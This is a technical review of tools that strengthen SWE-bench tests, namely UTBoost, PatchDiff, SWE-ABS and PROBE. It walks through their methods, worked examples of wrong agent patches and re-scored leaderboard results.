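Rigger and Su relate this special case to differential testing, and in UTBoost there is little practical difference between the two. However, a developer who uses intramorphic testing has chosen the change and knows what it should do. In UTBoost, an agent wrote the other component, and we are trying to find out whether it is equivalent to the reference.

The comparison is between test results, not raw outputs, so each new test has four possible outcomes:

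| Reference patch | Candidate patch | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | The test shows no difference. |
| fails | fails | The test is faulty, or both patches are wrong. |
| passes | fails | The candidate is wrong, or the test is too specific. |
| fails | passes | The reference is wrong, or the test is. |

If the model misread the issue and wrote a test that no sensible patch could pass, the candidate and the reference patch both fail it, and UTBoost does not flag the candidate. This removes many bad tests automatically, but it also means UTBoost cannot detect a mistake that the candidate shares with the reference.

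The last two rows require judgment. Two of the researchers, each with four years of experience in software testing, reviewed the tests and patches behind every discrepancy and agreed on whether the original tests were inadequate. They added the new tests to the suite only after this review, so UTBoost is not fully automatic. Generating tests with the language model costs about $1.60 per task, which is cheap compared with the time of two experts.

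### Missing data in seaborn

The main example in the paper comes from seaborn, a Python library for drawing statistical charts. Its class `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and a user reported that it failed when some of the values were missing. The developers' fix and the patch by IBM's agent SWE-1.0 handle this differently. In simplified form:

```python
# reference patch: remove each row that lacks x or y
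data = data.dropna(subset=["x", "y"])

# candidate patch: clean the two columns separately
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("...")
```

The developers' test blanks out five whole rows, so x and y lose the same five values, their lengths still match, and the candidate passes. UTBoost's new test has seven rows, with one x missing and every y present, so the candidate is left with six x values and seven y values and raises an error.

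| Missing values | Reference patch | Candidate patch | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y in the same rows | fits the complete rows | fits the complete rows | developers' test |
| x in one row | fits the complete rows | raises an error | UTBoost's test |
| x in one row, y in another | fits the complete rows | fits wrongly paired values | neither test |

The last row follows from the code and is arguably the worst case. Both columns lose one value, so the lengths match and the candidate raises no error. But between the two gaps, it pairs each x with the y from a different row, so it draws the wrong curve.

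The issue makes the error in the second row hard to defend as a deliberate choice, even though the agent wrote a clear message for it. In the release notes for seaborn *v0.12.1 (October 2022)*, the developers describe the change as making `PolyFit` "robust to missing data", and a column with one gap is about the most ordinary kind of missing data.

GPT-4o also did not have to calculate the right curve to write the new test. Like the developers' test, it calls `PolyFit` twice, once on the data with the gap and once after removing the incomplete row, and requires the two results to be equal. Rigger and Su describe this kind of check as *metamorphic testing*, in which the tester knows how the outputs for two related inputs should compare without knowing either output. It works only when such a relation exists, but then a language model can write a reliable test without calculating the expected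 output.

### What the new tests caught

Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost to the patches of 44 agents on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 45 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, as of December 15, 2024. They found 36 distinct tasks with insufficient tests, 13 of which are in both subsets. Verified contains 26 of the 36, even though OpenAI had hired 93 developers to screen that subset.

| | Lite | Verified |
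|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 | 26 |
| Passing patches on those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Rejected with the corrected parser | 64 | 79 |
| Rejected by either | 176 | 169 |

The new tests rejected 28% of the passing patches on the affected Lite tasks and 16% on the affected Verified tasks. These percentages cover only the tasks where UTBoost had already found a gap, so they don't estimate how often a passing patch is wrong in general. Going by the leaderboard tables, the agents had about 3,450 passing patches on all of Lite and 7,500 on all of Verified. The new tests rejected 176 of the Lite patches (about 5%) and 169 of the Verified patches (about 2%).

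The paper reports 345 wrong patches, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified, but 83 of them were caught only by the corrected parser and not by the generated tests. We can find how many patches both methods rejected by adding their separate counts and subtracting the total for each benchmark. On Verified, the overlap is only two patches, and the parser alone caught 77. On Lite, the overlap is 58, and the parser alone caught six.

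UTBoost and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* both evaluate the same version of the agent OpenHands, which originally scored 53.0% on Verified. Running all the developers' tests rejected 19 of its patches and lowered its score to 49.2%. UTBoost's new tests and corrected parser together rejected six and lowered it to 51.8%. This is only one agent, and the count of 19 relies on automatic filters, whereas two people checked the discrepancies behind UTBoost's new tests. Still, anyone building a reward from repository tests should probably start with the full existing suite.

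The corrections changed the ranks of 18 of the 44 agents on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified, but no agent moved more than three places in the order of Yu and colleagues' tables. Many agents had such close scores that a difference of one or two patches was enough to swap them. Amazon's Q Developer Agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. The corrections removed seven of Amazon's passing patches and three of devlo's, which left both agents at 53.6%.

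### The limits of UTBoost, and a lower count

UTBoost needs at least one agent patch that passes the issue tests, to compare with the reference patch. At the time, agents had solved 224 of the 300 Lite tasks and 81.6% of the Verified tasks, so UTBoost could not be used on the remaining 76 and 92 tasks. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, because a task that no patch passes has no false positives to remove. In training, though, the first patch to pass a hard task may well be wrong, and the original tests are then the only check on whether it is rewarded.

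Yu and colleagues tried only GPT-4o, which was already an older model when the paper came out in July 2025. UTGenerator also follows a fixed sequence of prompts. The paper acknowledges that an agent might do better if it could explore the project, run its own tests and revise them. So when UTBoost finds no gap in a task's tests, this is weak evidence that the tests are good.

*SWE-ABS*, which uses deliberately wrong patches to find gaps in tests, reports that UTBoost strengthened only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks, compared with 26 in the original UTBoost paper, and rejected 105 of 11,041 passing patches. Boxi Yu and Pinjia He worked on both papers, so the later team is unlikely to have misunderstood the tool.

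A more likely reason is that the two papers tested different patches. *SWE-ABS* counts a task as strengthened if at least one patch that used to pass now fails, and its patches came from the 30 best agents at the end of 2025. The weakest of those agents scored 70.4%, while the best agent in the UTBoost study scored 55.0%. A task drops out of the count if none of the newer agents makes the mistakes its extra tests are meant to catch. *SWE-ABS* does not discuss the discrepancy, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the number of strengthened tasks depends as much on the agents as on the tests. On the ten tasks that remain, UTBoost's tests still reject an average of between 10 and 11 of the newer agents' patches per task, out of at most 30.

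## Running the candidate patch against the reference patch

UTBoost's language model writes its tests without seeing either patch, so it exposes a wrong candidate only if a test happens to run the faulty code in a way that reveals the mistake. A more direct method is to show the model both patches and ask for a test that gives different results on them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduces PatchDiff, a tool that works this way.

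### What follows from a difference

For each input i, let S(i) be the set of acceptable results, r(i) the result with the reference patch, and c(i) the result with the candidate. If the reference is correct, r(i) is always in S(i). If the candidate is wrong, there is at least one input for which c(i) is not in S(i). The two results cannot be equal on that input:

- r(i) ∈ S(i) and c(i) ∉ S(i) ⇒ c(i) ≠ r(i).

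A search through every possible input would find every wrong patch. Real tools try only a few inputs, so a search that finds no difference between the candidate and the reference does not prove the candidate correct.

A difference from the reference on input i shows that a patch is wrong only if the reference's output r(i) is the only member of S(i), the set of acceptable outputs. S(i) may have other members if the issue leaves the behavior open or if nobody should ever pass that input, and the reference itself may be wrong.

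### Earlier tools for program repair

Researchers in program repair had already compared patches with a developer's fix. Xin and Reiss (2017), in *Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation*, divide inputs into those the old program handled correctly and those it didn't. A bad patch either breaks the program's behavior on some of the first group or fails to correct it on some of the second. Xin and Reiss assume a single correct program, so they count every difference from it as an error.

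DiffTGen, a tool for Java programs, first looks for inputs on which the old program and the patched program behave differently. To find them, it inserts statements that do nothing at points that a test reaches only if the two programs would take different paths, and has the test generator EvoSuite try to reach those points. If the outputs differ, DiffTGen uses the developers' fixed version to determine which is right.

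In one example, a function that converts text such as "yes" or "true" to a truth value crashed on "tru". A repair tool stopped the crash by changing a condition for three-letter words that begin with a capital Y. The changed condition applied to every three-letter word that did not begin with a lowercase y, and the code after it checked only the last two letters. DiffTGen found that the patched function returned true for "@es", while the old function and the developers' version both returned false.

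DiffTGen exposed 39 of 79 patches that were probably wrong, taking about seven minutes per patch. It looks for differences in behavior between the old program and the patched one, so it misses an incomplete fix on any input where the patch didn't change the program's behavior.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, managed without a developer's fix. They recorded which statements each test executed before and after the patch. A good patch should barely affect a test that already passed, but should clearly change what happens in a test that used to fail. They measured the distance between two sequences of statements, a and b, as

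- distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|),

where LCS is the longest sequence obtainable from both by deleting statements. One bad patch made a chart-drawing function return immediately. The tests checked only for exceptions, so they passed, but a test that had previously drawn a chart now skipped nearly all of that code. The method rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones. However, Wu and colleagues point out that it also rejected 16 of 194 patches written by developers, because a legitimate fix can change a program's path considerably.

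The largest of these studies is by Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*. They generated about 4.5 million tests from the developers' fixed programs and ran them on 638 patches by 14 repair tools. In earlier manual reviews, other researchers had judged 381 of these patches wrong. The tests caught 274 of those (72%), and DiffTGen caught 143. DiffTGen caught fewer partly because it compares only output values, while the new tests also detected when one program raised an exception and the other did not.

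The same tests failed on 16 of the 257 patches that had been judged correct. Ten of these really were wrong, as the researchers who had originally approved them agreed. The other six were false alarms:

- One test set a numerical tolerance to about −1397, although a negative tolerance is meaningless.
- Two patches raised the right exception, but from a different function.
- One patch calculated a sum of logarithms as 15.104412573075518, while the developers' version looked up a stored value ending in 516.
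- Two differences came from flaws in the developers' own fixes. In one case, the candidate reported an invalid value that the reference silently ignored.

Ye and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as six out of 257, or 2.3%. But 160 of those patches had the same code as the developer's fix, so they could not have behaved differently. Without those 160 and the ten wrong patches, the rate is six out of 87, or 6.9%. Even this rate may be too low for GitHub issues. Researchers had approved a patch only if it was identical to the developer's fix or seemed equivalent to it, so the collection contained few correct patches that handled something differently on purpose.

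### How PatchDiff finds a difference

Test generators of this kind do much worse on programs that need complicated inputs. On Closure, a JavaScript compiler, Ye and colleagues' tests caught only nine of 37 wrong patches. PatchDiff therefore uses the project's existing tests to show a language model how to set up the inputs.

It first skips any candidate whose code is identical to the reference apart from comments. For the others, it goes through the following steps:

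1. **Choosing functions to test.** PatchDiff runs all the project's tests under both patches and records every chain of calls from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in the chain that is not part of a test becomes a *target function*. If a test calls `a`, `a` calls `b`, and a patch changed `b`, the target is `a`. PatchDiff keeps the ten targets with the shortest chains, because a short chain makes it easier to work out how the change affects the target.
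2. **Collecting code.** It gathers the files that contain the functions in these chains and deletes the unrelated functions from them. A comment marks each line where a test calls the target.
3. **Writing tests.** The model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the target function, both patches, the collected code and an example chain for each patch. It first reasons about how the changes affect the target, then writes a test file that should pass under one patch and fail under the other. It does this ten times per target, so one candidate can have up to 100 test files.
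4. **Repairing tests.** If a file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model sees the results under the reference patch and corrects the tests so that they pass there. PatchDiff allows two rounds of this.
5. **Removing tests that miss the target.** PatchDiff records the calls that each successful test makes, and discards the test if it enters the project's code through any function other than the target.
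6. **Removing flaky tests.** It runs each remaining test 20 times under each patch. The test stays if it passes all 20 times under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

Developers usually expect specific behavior from a function that their own tests call, so a difference between the two patches in that function is more likely to matter than one in an obscure helper. The repair step is riskier because it can turn whatever the reference patch happens to return into the expected output.

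Even with 40 runs, the last rule can also keep tests that fail at random. Wu and colleagues note that it requires one patch to pass every time but the other to fail only at least once. Suppose a test is unrelated to either patch and fails at random in 5% of runs. The probability that it passes 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other is 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%. The test reaches this step only if it has already given different results under the two patches, which happens by chance about 10% of the time. The rule reliably removes tests that often fail at random, but not those that occasionally do. Requiring the second patch to fail all 20 runs would remove nearly all of these, but it would also remove tests that show a real difference only in some runs.

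### An imaginary coordinate in SymPy

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. It normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can turn this off with `evaluate(False)`. One user found that creating the point (1, 2) in this mode failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although both coordinates are real.

The old code calls `im(a)` to get the imaginary part of each coordinate and raises the error if the result counts as true. With evaluation off, `im(a)` always counts as true, even for a real number. In simplified form, the developers' fix and the patch by the agent CodeStory were:

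```python
# old code
if any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("...")

# reference patch
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("...")

# candidate patch
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError("...")
```

The reference patch checks whether the imaginary part is actually zero. The candidate skips the check whenever evaluation is off, which stops the false error but also allows imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit, and passes only if the call raises an error.

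| Call | Old code | Reference patch | Candidate patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Point2D(1, 2)` under `evaluate(False)` | error | creates the point | creates the point |
| `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)` | error | error | creates the point |

The difference in the second row is good evidence of a mistake because it does not depend on the reference patch alone. The old code also rejected this point, the rule appears in the error message, and the issue contains no request to change it. In Xin and Reiss's terms, the candidate broke an input that the old program had handled correctly.

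The mistake is hard to see by reading the patches, because a reviewer has to know what `im` returns with evaluation off. The test can also be reused, unlike a reviewer's written verdict on one patch, because any later candidate that disables the check in the same way will fail it.

### How many patches differed

The study ran PatchDiff on the same 877 passing patches by three agents on which it had run all the developers' tests. PatchDiff found a differentiating test for 260 of them, or 29.6%. The share was 29.3% for CodeStory, 32.2% for LearnByInteract and 27.2% for OpenHands. Wu and colleagues combined these results with those from the developers' tests:

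| | Failed a developer test | Passed all developer tests |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff found a difference | 45 | 215 |
| PatchDiff found no difference | 23 | 594 |

Of the 260 patches in which PatchDiff found a difference, 215 had passed every developer test. The table also shows roughly how much PatchDiff misses. All 68 patches in the first column differ from the reference, because each fails a developer test that the reference passes. PatchDiff found a difference in only 45 of them, or 66%. The other 23 were not unusually hard to distinguish from the reference, since an ordinary project test already did so. PatchDiff's failure to find a difference in the 594 patches in the last cell therefore doesn't show that they are correct.

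The study's own inspection does not support treating every patch that differed from the reference as wrong. If they were all wrong, the agents' success rates would fall by an average of 17.3 percentage points, and LearnByInteract's lead over OpenHands on the leaderboard would shrink from 7.2 points to 2.2.

The researchers also compared PatchDiff with two existing test generators for Python. Pynguin searches for tests that reach as much code as possible, and CoverUp uses a language model for the same purpose. Both need Python 3.10 or later, which only 14.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified use, so the comparison covered 133 patches.

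| Tool | Patches with generated tests | Patches with a differentiating test |
|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 117 | 56 |
| CoverUp | 40 | 0 |
| Pynguin | 3 | 0 |

Most of PatchDiff's advantage in this comparison came from being able to produce tests at all. It wrote tests for every patch except the 16 it skipped, of which 15 were identical to the reference and one had a syntax error. Pynguin crashed on 93 patches, possibly because of a bug in Pynguin itself, so its result gives little evidence about its search method. CoverUp often failed to set up what a project needed, such as Django's database, and the researchers had not given it the existing tests to copy from. In the 40 cases where CoverUp did produce tests, it still found no difference between the patch and the reference, which suggests that reaching the changed code is not enough to reveal one.

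### Why the patches differed

The researchers sampled 77 of the 260 patches and worked out the cause of each difference. They split every patch into its separate changes to the program's behavior and matched the changes in the candidate with those in the reference.

| Cause of the difference | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behavior in different ways | 36 (46.8%) | Two ways of adding a comma to a tuple in SymPy |
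| The candidate makes an extra change | 21 (27.3%) | Special treatment of the input 0 in SymPy |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) | In Django, a new parent class instead of a new condition for reporting an error |
| The candidate lacks a change | 4 (5.2%) | In the plotting library Matplotlib, a fix to one function instead of two |

Agents were much more likely to do too much than too little. Of the 21 patches with extra changes, 13 handled additional situations, for example with a new safety check, and eight altered the program's logic elsewhere. An added safety check may well improve the program, but it makes the patch differ from the reference.

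The study attributes eight of the 21 incorrect patches in the sample (38%) to faulty extra changes, and suggests that extra changes can be a sign of an incorrect patch. The evidence for this is weak, because 14 of the other 56 patches (25%) also had extra changes, and a gap of this size could easily be chance in such a small sample.

The tuple example shows that a reference can be wrong. The function writes Python code as text, and a tuple with one element needs a comma before the closing bracket, as in `(x,)`. The reference always adds that comma, so, going by the published code, it turns an empty tuple into `(,)`, which is not valid Python. LearnByInteract's patch leaves the comma out when the tuple is empty and correctly produces `()`.

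### What a difference proves

One of the researchers then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, and discussed unclear cases with another. They based their judgments on the issue, the code, the developers' tests and PatchDiff's tests. A patch counted as correct if it met the requirements in the issue without introducing errors.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 (28.6%) |
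| Correct | 4 (5.2%) |
| Undecidable | 51 (66.2%) |

Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, like the SymPy patch that let imaginary coordinates through. Six solved only part of the problem. One was meant to let a scikit-learn function accept a fraction between 0 and 1 as a setting, but the function still raised an error for some fractions. Three made unnecessary changes that did harm, including one that repeated a line of code, which put duplicate items in a list. The last two contained simple programming errors. One tried to catch `SympifyError` in a file that did not define that name, and the issue tests did not run the faulty line.

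For two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a change in the reference patch that was unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff used an input for which the program has no defined behavior.

The undecidable group includes CodeStory's patch for Matplotlib. A user could not save a figure with Python's `pickle` module because of the figure's canvas, the object that displays it. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to `None` after loading. The reference patch looks up the canvas whenever a program needs it, so the canvas is still accessible after loading. CodeStory's approach is common practice, and the issue contains no requirement about the canvas after loading, so the researchers could not tell whether the patch was acceptable.

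Suppose a training system automatically rejected every patch for which PatchDiff found a difference. Let u be the number of undecidable patches that are really wrong. The share of justified rejections would be

- (22 + u) / 77, where 0 ≤ u ≤ 51.

This is 28.6% if all the undecidable patches are acceptable and 94.8% if none are. It is 84.6% among the 26 decided cases, but there is no reason to assume the undecidable ones would divide the same way. They are undecidable because the requirements are vague, whereas many of the decided errors are obvious once a test exposes them.

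The lower end of the range seems more relevant to a reward. An agent has the issue and the repository, but not the reference patch. If two researchers who also had the reference couldn't work out what the issue required, the agent probably couldn't have either. Penalizing it for such a difference mostly trains it to guess what a particular developer did. One argument for being stricter is that an unspecified detail can still cause trouble later, and a maintainer who knows the project might have settled many of these cases. But then the maintainer's judgment would justify rejecting the patch, and the difference from the reference would only have drawn attention to it.

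The results are less favorable still for anyone who already runs the full developer suite, because that suite had rejected 11 of the 22 incorrect patches in the sample. Of the 66 patches that remain, 11 are incorrect, four are correct and 51 are undecidable, so the share of justified rejections could be as low as 16.7%. PatchDiff finds errors that all the developers' tests miss, but its output needs a further check before it can serve as an automatic verdict. The researchers recommend that people review the differences and add to the benchmark only the tests that expose a real error.

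### Estimating how many passing patches are wrong

The study extends its result from the sample to all 877 patches. If 22 of every 77 patches with a difference are incorrect, then about 74 of the 260 such patches are incorrect. The developers' tests caught another 23 for which PatchDiff found no difference. That makes about 97 incorrect patches, or 11.1% of the total, though the study gives 11.0%.

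*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* gives two figures for how much the errors inflate success rates, 6.2 percentage points in the abstract and 6.4 in the text. The second is the product of 11.0% and the agents' average success rate of 58.5%. Calculating directly from the counts gives 6.5 points. These discrepancies are small compared with the sampling error, which the researchers report as about nine percentage points either way.

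A slightly better estimate uses the sample only for patches whose correctness is unknown. The developers' tests had already shown 68 patches to be incorrect. If 11 in 66 of the 215 patches that only PatchDiff flagged are also incorrect, as in the sample, that adds about 36. The total is then 104 patches, or 11.8%.

Both calculations count every undecidable patch as correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the study's method would give about 31% instead of 11%. Both calculations also leave out any errors among the 594 patches that passed every check. So 11% is better read as a cautious estimate of the errors these two methods can demonstrate than as the share of passing patches that are wrong. Wu and colleagues chose to use only the direct counts, not the extrapolation.

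PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch in 29.6% of passing patches, a figure that is easy to mistake for the share that are wrong. In an inspected sample of those differing patches, 28.6% were certainly incorrect. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) correctly distinguishes the two figures. Multiplying them gives an estimate that 8.5% of all passing patches both differ from the reference in PatchDiff's tests and are certainly incorrect.

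## Using deliberately wrong patches to find what the tests miss

PatchDiff needs a candidate patch before it can write a test, so its tests differ from one patch to the next. For training, it would be better to have a fixed set of tests for each task before the first rollout. SWE-ABS and PROBE achieve this by making their own wrong patches. They alter the reference patch, find which altered versions the existing tests still accept, and write new tests that reject those versions.

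### Mutation testing

The underlying technique dates from the 1970s. A tool makes mutants of a working program, as EvalPlus does with its reference solutions, and counts how many of them the tests kill. If M is the set of mutants, the *mutation score* of a test suite T is

- μ(T) = |{m ∈ M : T kills m}| / |M|.

Each surviving mutant is a concrete change to the code that no test would detect.

A high mutation score is much harder to reach than high coverage, because tests can reach every branch and still miss a wrong boundary, as with `shorten`. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language model's tests often missed such an error in a function that checks dates, because they did not include the first day of the month. For another function, the model's tests reached every line and branch but had a mutation score of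 4%.

Some mutants cannot be killed because they behave like the original on every input. For example, a mutant of the toy function `shorten` might return `text[:limit]` instead of `text` when the text fits the limit, but cutting a text that already fits changes nothing. If such an *equivalent mutant* survives, that is no evidence against the tests, and there is no general procedure for recognizing one.

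Changing a single symbol also rarely produces the kind of mistake an agent makes. In *SWE-Mutation* (2026), a benchmark for test-writing models, the models' tests detected 71.0% of conventional mutants on average, but only 39.8% of those written by an agent. SWE-ABS and PROBE therefore both have a language model write mutants.

Researchers can also use mutants to grade a single test. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) runs each generated test on a pool of altered patches and calculates its *laxity rate*, the share of those patches that pass the generated test but fail the developers' test. Because the developers' tests are the standard, the rate leaves out mistakes that they also miss, which are the ones SWE-ABS and PROBE look for.

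### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

SWE-ABS first asks GPT-5 to write more tests. The model works in a copy of the project with the reference patch applied. It reads the issue, the patch and the developers' tests, then writes a new test file meant to cover as many unusual cases as possible. If a test fails, the model adjusts the input or the expected output until the test passes, so the reference patch's behavior is treated as correct. SWE-ABS then prompts the model to loosen any test that is tied too closely to the reference.

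The next step checks whether these tests run all the code that the patch affects. *Program slicing* finds this code by following the program's variables. Suppose a patch changes the line that calculates the tax in this function:

```python
def amount_due(prices, rate, name):
    total = sum(prices)
    title = "Bill for " + name
    tax = total * rate        # changed by the patch
    due = total + tax
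    if due > 100:
        due = due - 5
    print(title)
    return due
```

The *backward slice* contains the lines that the changed line depends on, here the calculation of `total`. The *forward slice* contains the lines that depend on the changed line. The variable `tax` affects `due`, which affects the condition, the discount and the returned value. The two lines about the title are in neither slice. If B and F are the two slices and E is the set of executable lines, which excludes comments and blank lines, the relevant lines are

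- R = (F ∪ B) ∩ E.

Including the changed line, that makes six lines in the body of this function. A test with a bill of 50 runs five of them and misses the discount. SWE-ABS gives the model a list of the missed lines and asks for tests that reach them. It follows dependencies for up to five steps and stays within the function or class that the patch changed, so it can overlook effects elsewhere in the project.

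In the second stage, the model receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and must write a mutant, which is a patch that is wrong but still passes those tests. It must also explain beforehand why the patch is wrong and why the tests will not catch it. SWE-ABS makes at most two mutants per task.

A good example comes from the astronomy library Astropy. To fix the issue, a file reader must treat capital and small letters the same, including in the word "NO", which marks missing data. The reference patch converts each value to capitals before comparing it with "NO". The deliberately wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no", but it passes every test because no test contains "No".

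The model's code does not always match its description. For a Matplotlib task, the model explained in detail how its mutant mishandled grid lines, but it submitted the reference patch with a comment missing. SWE-ABS therefore uses a majority vote of three language-model judges to decide whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the reference. On a random sample of 100 mutants, the votes on equivalence agreed with human judgments in 98% of cases. That figure would be more informative with a count of the equivalent mutants in the sample. If 95 of the 100 were not equivalent, a judge that always answered "not equivalent" would be right 95% of the time.

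Let P be the relevant mutants and T the tests from the first stage, and write p ⊨ T if p passes every test in T. Two kinds of mutant reveal a fault in the tests:

- false negatives: {p ∈ P : p is equivalent and p ⊭ T}
- false positives: {p ∈ P : p is not equivalent and p ⊨ T}

A false negative does what the reference patch does but still fails, so some test must be checking an incidental detail. The model then loosens that test. For a false positive, the model gets two copies of the project, one with the reference patch and one with the mutant, and has up to three attempts to write a test that passes in the first and fails in the second. The remaining mutants pass or fail as they should, so they lead to no changes.

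### A password that is not a string

The leading example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django task, django-10973. Django can start `psql`, the command-line program for the database PostgreSQL, and has to give it the user's password. In *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Daniel Bowring suggested passing the password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`, to make the code simpler and more reliable. Many agents wrote almost the same patch as the developers:

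```python
# reference patch
if passwd:
    env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)
subprocess.run(args, env=env)

# candidate patch
if passwd:
    env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd
subprocess.run(args, env=env)
```

Environment variables must be strings, so the candidate fails if the configured password is a number. Django's own test replaces `subprocess.run` with a stand-in and reads back `PGPASSWORD`, but it uses only string passwords. The new test uses an integer and rejects 25 patches that had passed.

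Those 25 patches may not be wrong. *SWE-ABS* describes the conversion to a string as a requirement of the issue, but Bowring's text contains nothing about passwords that are not strings. Django's earlier code did not handle them either. It passed the password to a helper function that calls `txt.replace`, a method integers do not have.

| Password | Old code | Reference patch | Candidate patch |
|---|---|---|---|
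| `"secret"` | works | works | works |
| `123456` | error | works | error |

The candidate does what the issue asks and breaks nothing that worked before, which is all a correct patch has to do. The reference patch is arguably better because it adds `str()`, and a numeric password is an easy mistake to make in a settings file, but that is a weak reason to give the candidate a reward of 0.

### What the SWE-ABS tests rejected

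*SWE-ABS* reports results for 11,041 passing patches by 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the same patches it used to assess UTBoost. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points.

TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved up to first with 65.4%. All 30 agents changed places, but only 8.4 points had separated the first from the last, so even small differences were bound to reorder them. The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* cite the agent Bloop's rise of 11 places as evidence that its patches were the most robust. However, Bloop lost 11.6 points, more than the 10.6 lost by OpenHands with GPT-5.

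The method behind these figures is partly manual. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and, for 53 of them, corrected tests that required incidental details of the reference patch. *SWE-ABS* then counts every patch that fails the corrected tests as incorrect, but the password example shows that these tests can still reject a correct patch. The 19.78% is therefore the share of patches that the tests reject, which may be higher than the share that is wrong.

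Two of the researchers classified the errors in 100 of the rejected patches. The preprint and the slides give different results:

| Type of error | Preprint | Slides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47 | 46 |
| Incomplete fix | 35 | 29 |
| Wrong data type | 7 | 13 |
| Boundary or off-by-one error | 7 | 12 |
| Other | 4 | none |

The slides also give the agreement between the classifications as a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The boundaries between the types are evidently not sharp, but several of the published examples are clear mistakes:

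- In Django's administration pages, a button for saving a copy should have depended on permission to add objects instead of permission to change them. The agent required both.
- The documentation tool Sphinx has to turn parsed Python code back into text. The agent's patch turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.
- In SymPy, an operation on an object of a user's own permutation class returned an object of the general class. The agent corrected this in one place and left the other places unchanged.

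*SWE-ABS* concludes from the small number of type and boundary errors that models have largely solved "surface-level code correctness". The sample can't support this, because all 100 patches had already passed the developers' tests, which would have removed many patches with simple errors. In the slides, type and boundary errors also make up a quarter of the sample.

The gains came mostly from the very first step:

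| Tests | Tasks with a rejected patch | Average fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial generated tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| With tests for missed lines | 198 | 11.30 |
| With tests against mutants as well | 251 | 14.56 |

The mutants added 44 tasks according to the preprint's text, but 53 according to its table and the slides. Either way, more than three-quarters of the tasks needed neither slicing nor mutants. For those, showing a strong model the reference patch and asking for unusual cases was enough. The table does show that the mutants, with no more than two per task, exposed gaps that the other two steps missed. It does not support the slides' claim that adversarial generation beat plain generation by a language model.

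The method also works on other benchmarks and with other models. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark with tasks in four programming languages, and the best agent scored 45.89% on it. The researchers sampled 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed. The strengthened tests rejected patches on 97 of them (64.7%), and scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, so weak tests are probably not unique to Verified. The higher rate does not show that Pro's tests are weaker, because the Pro sample excluded tasks that no agent had passed, which cannot count as strengthened. GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened 31 of 50 tasks from Verified, but scores fell by 19.40 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.93 with GLM-4.7's.

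### How PROBE starts from the mutants

In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) present PROBE, which an earlier version of the paper calls STING. The tool identifies what the developers' tests fail to check before it writes new ones. Unlike UTBoost, it doesn't need agent patches to find these gaps.

PROBE changes only the *patch region*, which is the whole function containing the lines the reference patch changed, or just those lines if they are outside any function. It makes altered versions of the patch, called variants, in two ways. A conventional program applies 32 rules, such as replacing a condition with `False`, `>` with `>=`, or `return x` with `return None`. It tries each rule ten times, at a random suitable place each time. GPT-5-mini then writes ten more variants per task. Its input includes the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests,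 and it can make several coordinated changes, for example to a condition and to the value returned when the condition holds.

PROBE discards duplicates, variants that differ from the reference only in comments, messages or names, and any that a language model judges equivalent. If V is the set of variants that remain and T the developers' tests, the survivors are

- S = {v ∈ V : v ⊨ T}.

GPT-5-mini compares each survivor with the reference patch and classifies the difference as either a violation of the issue or a legitimate alternative. It then writes tests that use only the program's public functions. PROBE keeps a new test if the reference patch passes it, at least one survivor fails it, and the test passes a set of checks for over-strictness.

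### Escaped text in Django

The main example is again from Django. The function `escape` makes text safe to show on a web page by replacing certain characters with codes. In the task django-11276, the developers changed the format of these codes, so that an apostrophe becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize`, finds web addresses in text and turns them into links. It has to convert the codes back into ordinary characters first, so the reference patch changes both functions, but the agent Trae changed only `escape`.

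| Check | Reference patch | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|
| The output of `escape` | new format | new format |
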